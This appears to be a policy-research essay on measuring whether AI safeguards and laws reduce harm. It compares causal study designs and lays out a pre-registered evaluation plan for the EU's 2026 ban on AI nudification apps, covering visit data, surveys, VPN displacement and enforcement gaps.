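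Unexpected growth can also make a projection wrong. Nudifiers are services that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Ten of the top sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million a year later. The two lists may not contain the same sites, but extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about 11 million visits. If a law had halved the 2026 traffic to 19 million, comparing that figure with the projection would have suggested that the law raised traffic by about three quarters.

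A developer's choices can bias a comparison in either direction. Among the AI incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues coded, compliance with the EU AI Act was 17 times as high when the company's internal monitoring had found the problem. They acknowledge that monitoring may not be the cause, since careful companies probably both monitor more and comply more. A comparison can also understate the effect of safeguards if a developer puts its strongest ones on its most dangerous model, just as states with many overdoses may be more likely to pass laws to prevent them.

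### From the situation to the design

The designs below are in rough order of preference, so an evaluator should usually take the first one that the situation allows:

| Situation | Design | Main threat | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can delay the safeguard for some users | Random holdout or random order of rollout | Harm to people outside the experiment | Each user's group, and harm for everyone in both groups |
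| The rule stops at an age, size or other cutoff | Regression discontinuity | People or companies choosing their side | Exact position of each unit, and harm on both sides |
| Places act at different times | Difference-in-differences | Companies following the strictest rule everywhere | Harm by place and month, from well before the first law |
| One place or platform acts and similar ones do not | Synthetic control | Growth in the targeted harm alone | A long series for the treated unit and about 20 donors |
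| Everyone is covered from the same day | Interrupted time series, with an outcome the rule cannot affect | Other changes on that day | The earlier trend, and who the users were before and after |
| The harm has never happened | Model of the mechanism, with trials of the links that can be measured | Inputs that rest on judgment | Attackers' success with and without the safeguard, and the time it takes to evade it |
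| None of these | Expert panel, before the outcome is known | Errors that all the experts share | A written description of the alternative world |

*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) calls for every before-and-after evaluation to report the data needed for the interrupted time series. A platform that seems safer after a change may just have lost its riskiest users.

A random rollout is a good way to evaluate a chatbot safeguard for minors, at least until a law requires the safeguard. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate which accounts belong to people under 18 and give them extra safeguards (OpenAI, 2026, *Our approach to age prediction*). Panzer reported that the EU would get the feature some weeks later (2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The delay made European teenagers an accidental comparison group, but they differ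 from American teenagers in too many ways to be a good one. OpenAI would have learned more by delaying the feature for the same few weeks for randomly chosen accounts.

State laws may soon rule that out. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). If an operator protects everyone, it has no comparison group. If it checks ages, the protections can end at the eighteenth birthday, and an evaluator can compare users just before and just after it, as Carpenter and Dobkin did with the drinking age. An evaluator would learn little about 13-year-olds this way. New York's law, which starts on January 1, 2027, requires providers to delete users' age data after verification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). This protects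 privacy but removes the birthdays that the comparison needs.

For a platform content rule, such as a ban on advertising nudifiers, a good comparison is another kind of prohibited content on the same platform. Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudifying tools on Facebook and Instagram over a few months in 2025. The evaluator should have reviewers check random samples of all ads from before and after the rule, instead of counting the ads the platform removes.

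An evaluator of a state law has to establish when it was in force and which states remain untreated. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that Colorado postponed its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems until at least June 2026, and that federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on election deepfakes. An evaluator who used the enactment date would treat these laws as in force when they were not. Blocked laws may be useful to evaluators, because the date of a court order probably has little to do with recent changes in the harm. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety would add to the variety among states. This variety lets evaluators compare states, although Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that such a patchwork complicates compliance.

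None of the comparisons works for a safeguard against mass-casualty misuse. The remaining option is a model like the one from Clymer and colleagues, using results from laboratory trials with the safeguards on and off and records of near misses.

### Evaluating the EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU began to apply a ban on nudifiers on December 2, 2026, so an evaluator can still plan the study before seeing any results. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that can easily be made to do it and lack adequate safeguards. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

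The harm to count is the number of people in the EU who have such an image made of them in a year. The best measure is again a repeated survey. A first round in early 2027 that asks about 2025 and 2026 can still provide a baseline, though people may misremember dates. If 2 percent of respondents are victims in a normal year and the ban halves that, detecting the change against a comparison region requires surveying about 6,400 people per region each year.

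In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that takes less work. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The search is easy to repeat, but only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Many of the rest had only leftover search results or a page that linked to a nudifier. If a later search found four members with such images instead of eight, the drop could easily be chance. Politicians are also not typical victims.

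The evaluator also needs a monthly series, and visits from the EU to nudifier sites are the obvious choice. Mantzarlis reports 6.3 million of these visits for October 2026, out of the 38 million worldwide, using estimates from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. Visits are only an intermediate outcome, since one visitor may make fifty images and another none. The list of sites should include every site that meets a fixed definition each month. With a fixed list of ten sites, traffic would appear to fall whenever an operator moved to a new domain.

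A synthetic control built from countries outside the EU can estimate how many visits there would have been without the ban. Australia can't be a donor, because three nudifier sites withdrew from the country after an official warning, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). The United States and Britain are doubtful donors. Shultz and colleagues note that both now require the removal of such images within 48 hours, which could reduce the demand for making them. The evaluator should leave both out of the main analysis and check whether including them changes the result.

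The best start date is May 7, 2026, rather than December 2. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on May 7, so operators could reasonably expect the law from that day. The baseline should end earlier, in December 2025. Agerpres' *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* (2026) reports that about 50 members of the European Parliament called for a ban in January 2026, after a scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The scandal itself could have changed traffic in the following months by advertising the technology or frightening users. The figure of 6.3 million visits shouldn't serve as the baseline, because it comes from five months after the agreement. With these dates, the evaluator can report one effect for May to November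 2026 and another for the period since the ban applied.

### Where the users might go

If sites block European visitors, some users will connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Suppose half of the 6.3 million visits shift this way and nothing else changes. Recorded visits from the EU fall to 3.15 million, while visits from elsewhere rise from 31.7 million to 34.85 million, a 10 percent increase. If an evaluator assumes that European visits would also have risen by 10 percent without the ban, the ban appears to have cut them by 55 percent, although it prevented none. Payment records would reveal the problem, because a VPN doesn't change the country that issued a card, but card companies would have to share them.

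Other users may run a model on their own computers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 24,105 nudified images and videos on one 4chan board in 41 days, most of them made with open-source models. The evaluator should repeat that count and track mentions of nudifying apps on Reddit, where *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found 3,683 submissions that named one. Many of the Reddit submissions are ads from users with referral codes, so they are more useful for finding new apps than for measuring use. Neither forum shows which users are European. Still, a large rise in both counts would be a warning sign, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more deepfake activity on other sites after the US law and the closure of MrDeepfakes.

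The main placebo test is the usual one on the donor countries. A second uses visits from the EU to ordinary pornography sites, which the ban doesn't cover. If those visits fall by a similar proportion, the cause is probably something other than the ban, such as a general increase in VPN use.

### What would count against the ban

The evaluator should register a threshold for failure now. It would be reasonable to judge the ban a failure if, by the end of 2027, the interval for the fall in European visits rules out a reduction of a quarter or more, and the survey finds no larger fall in new victims in the EU than elsewhere. A quarter is arbitrary, but less so than a number chosen after the results are known. A fall in visits with no fall in victims would also count against the ban, because it would suggest people had found other tools. If the interval includes both zero and a large reduction,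 the study is inconclusive.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The authorities had hardly had time to act, so this isn't evidence that the ban failed. Enforcement may remain uneven, though. The Austrian Green party said that day that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). If most countries never enforce it, a null result would show only that passing the ban was not enough, since an enforced ban might still work.

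Even in a well-run study, the evaluator can estimate only the combined effect of the ban and two other EU actions that took effect the same day. The European Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*), and a duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form began to apply to older systems (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If the ban leads a site to close worldwide, visits fall in the donor countries too, and the estimate will be too small. It will also remain unknown how many companies decided not to launch a nudifier.

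It's also hard to tell whether a site's safeguards work. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid using anyone's photo without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so this doesn't prove the sites would do the same with a real person's photo.

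### What developers and lawmakers could do beforehand

Releasing a safeguard to users in random order would help most with evaluation, but it also faces the strongest objection. If a teenager comes to harm while waiting for a protection that others already have, the family will ask why the company chose at random who had to wait. OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT in 2025, so its lawyers would probably object. Short delays reduce the risk but reveal only short-term effects. Chou and colleagues describe an alternative called shadow logging, in which a company records what a second system would have answered without showing it to users. A company could protect everyone and log the answers that a model without the safeguard would have given. This counts the harmful answers averted, but it can't show what users would have done after reading them.

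Regulators could draw lots to decide which cases to open first. The objection is that people in the same position deserve equal treatment, and that victims of the sites at the end of the list wait longer. But regulators have limited staff, so some victims have to wait anyway, as some people did for the Ebola vaccine in Guinea. Regulators could open the most serious cases first, such as those involving children, and draw lots for the rest. They would have to keep the order secret. Users of a closed site may move to one that is still open, so it would be better to randomize the order in which countries block access, even though 27 countries is a small sample.

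Exposure data cost less to collect. Developers could report the number of conversations or generated images by country and month. They will object that competitors could learn from the figures, but delaying publication by some months would partly address this. Illegal services won't report anything, but Mantzarlis found that nudifiers depend on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which could count the traffic. Those companies may be reluctant to document how much they serve such sites.

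Lawmakers should also keep definitions fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that policymakers can't combine studies that define and measure things differently. But fixed definitions go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a classification by technology that predates today's language models would now put most incidents under "other". A sensible compromise is a short, fixed list of harms, such as deaths and financial losses, alongside categories that lawmakers can revise.

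EU rules already provide for researcher access to data from the largest platforms, but companies don't always grant it. AlgorithmWatch got data from Apple and Google for its work on nudifiers, while X refused, according to the group's *Stop nudifying deepfakes*. Studies that use only willing companies' data may describe the most careful part of the industry. Companies can fairly object that conversations are private and that details of safeguards could help attackers. Researchers can reduce both problems by sending their code to the company and receiving only totals, but they then have to trust that the company ran it on complete data.

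Access to nudifiers themselves needs a different arrangement. Mantzarlis suggests legally protecting testers who use real photos that volunteers have donated for the purpose. Similarly, the regulation already leaves room for authorized testing for child sexual abuse material if national law allows it. The volunteers would take a real risk, because a site that ignores the law might also keep their photos.
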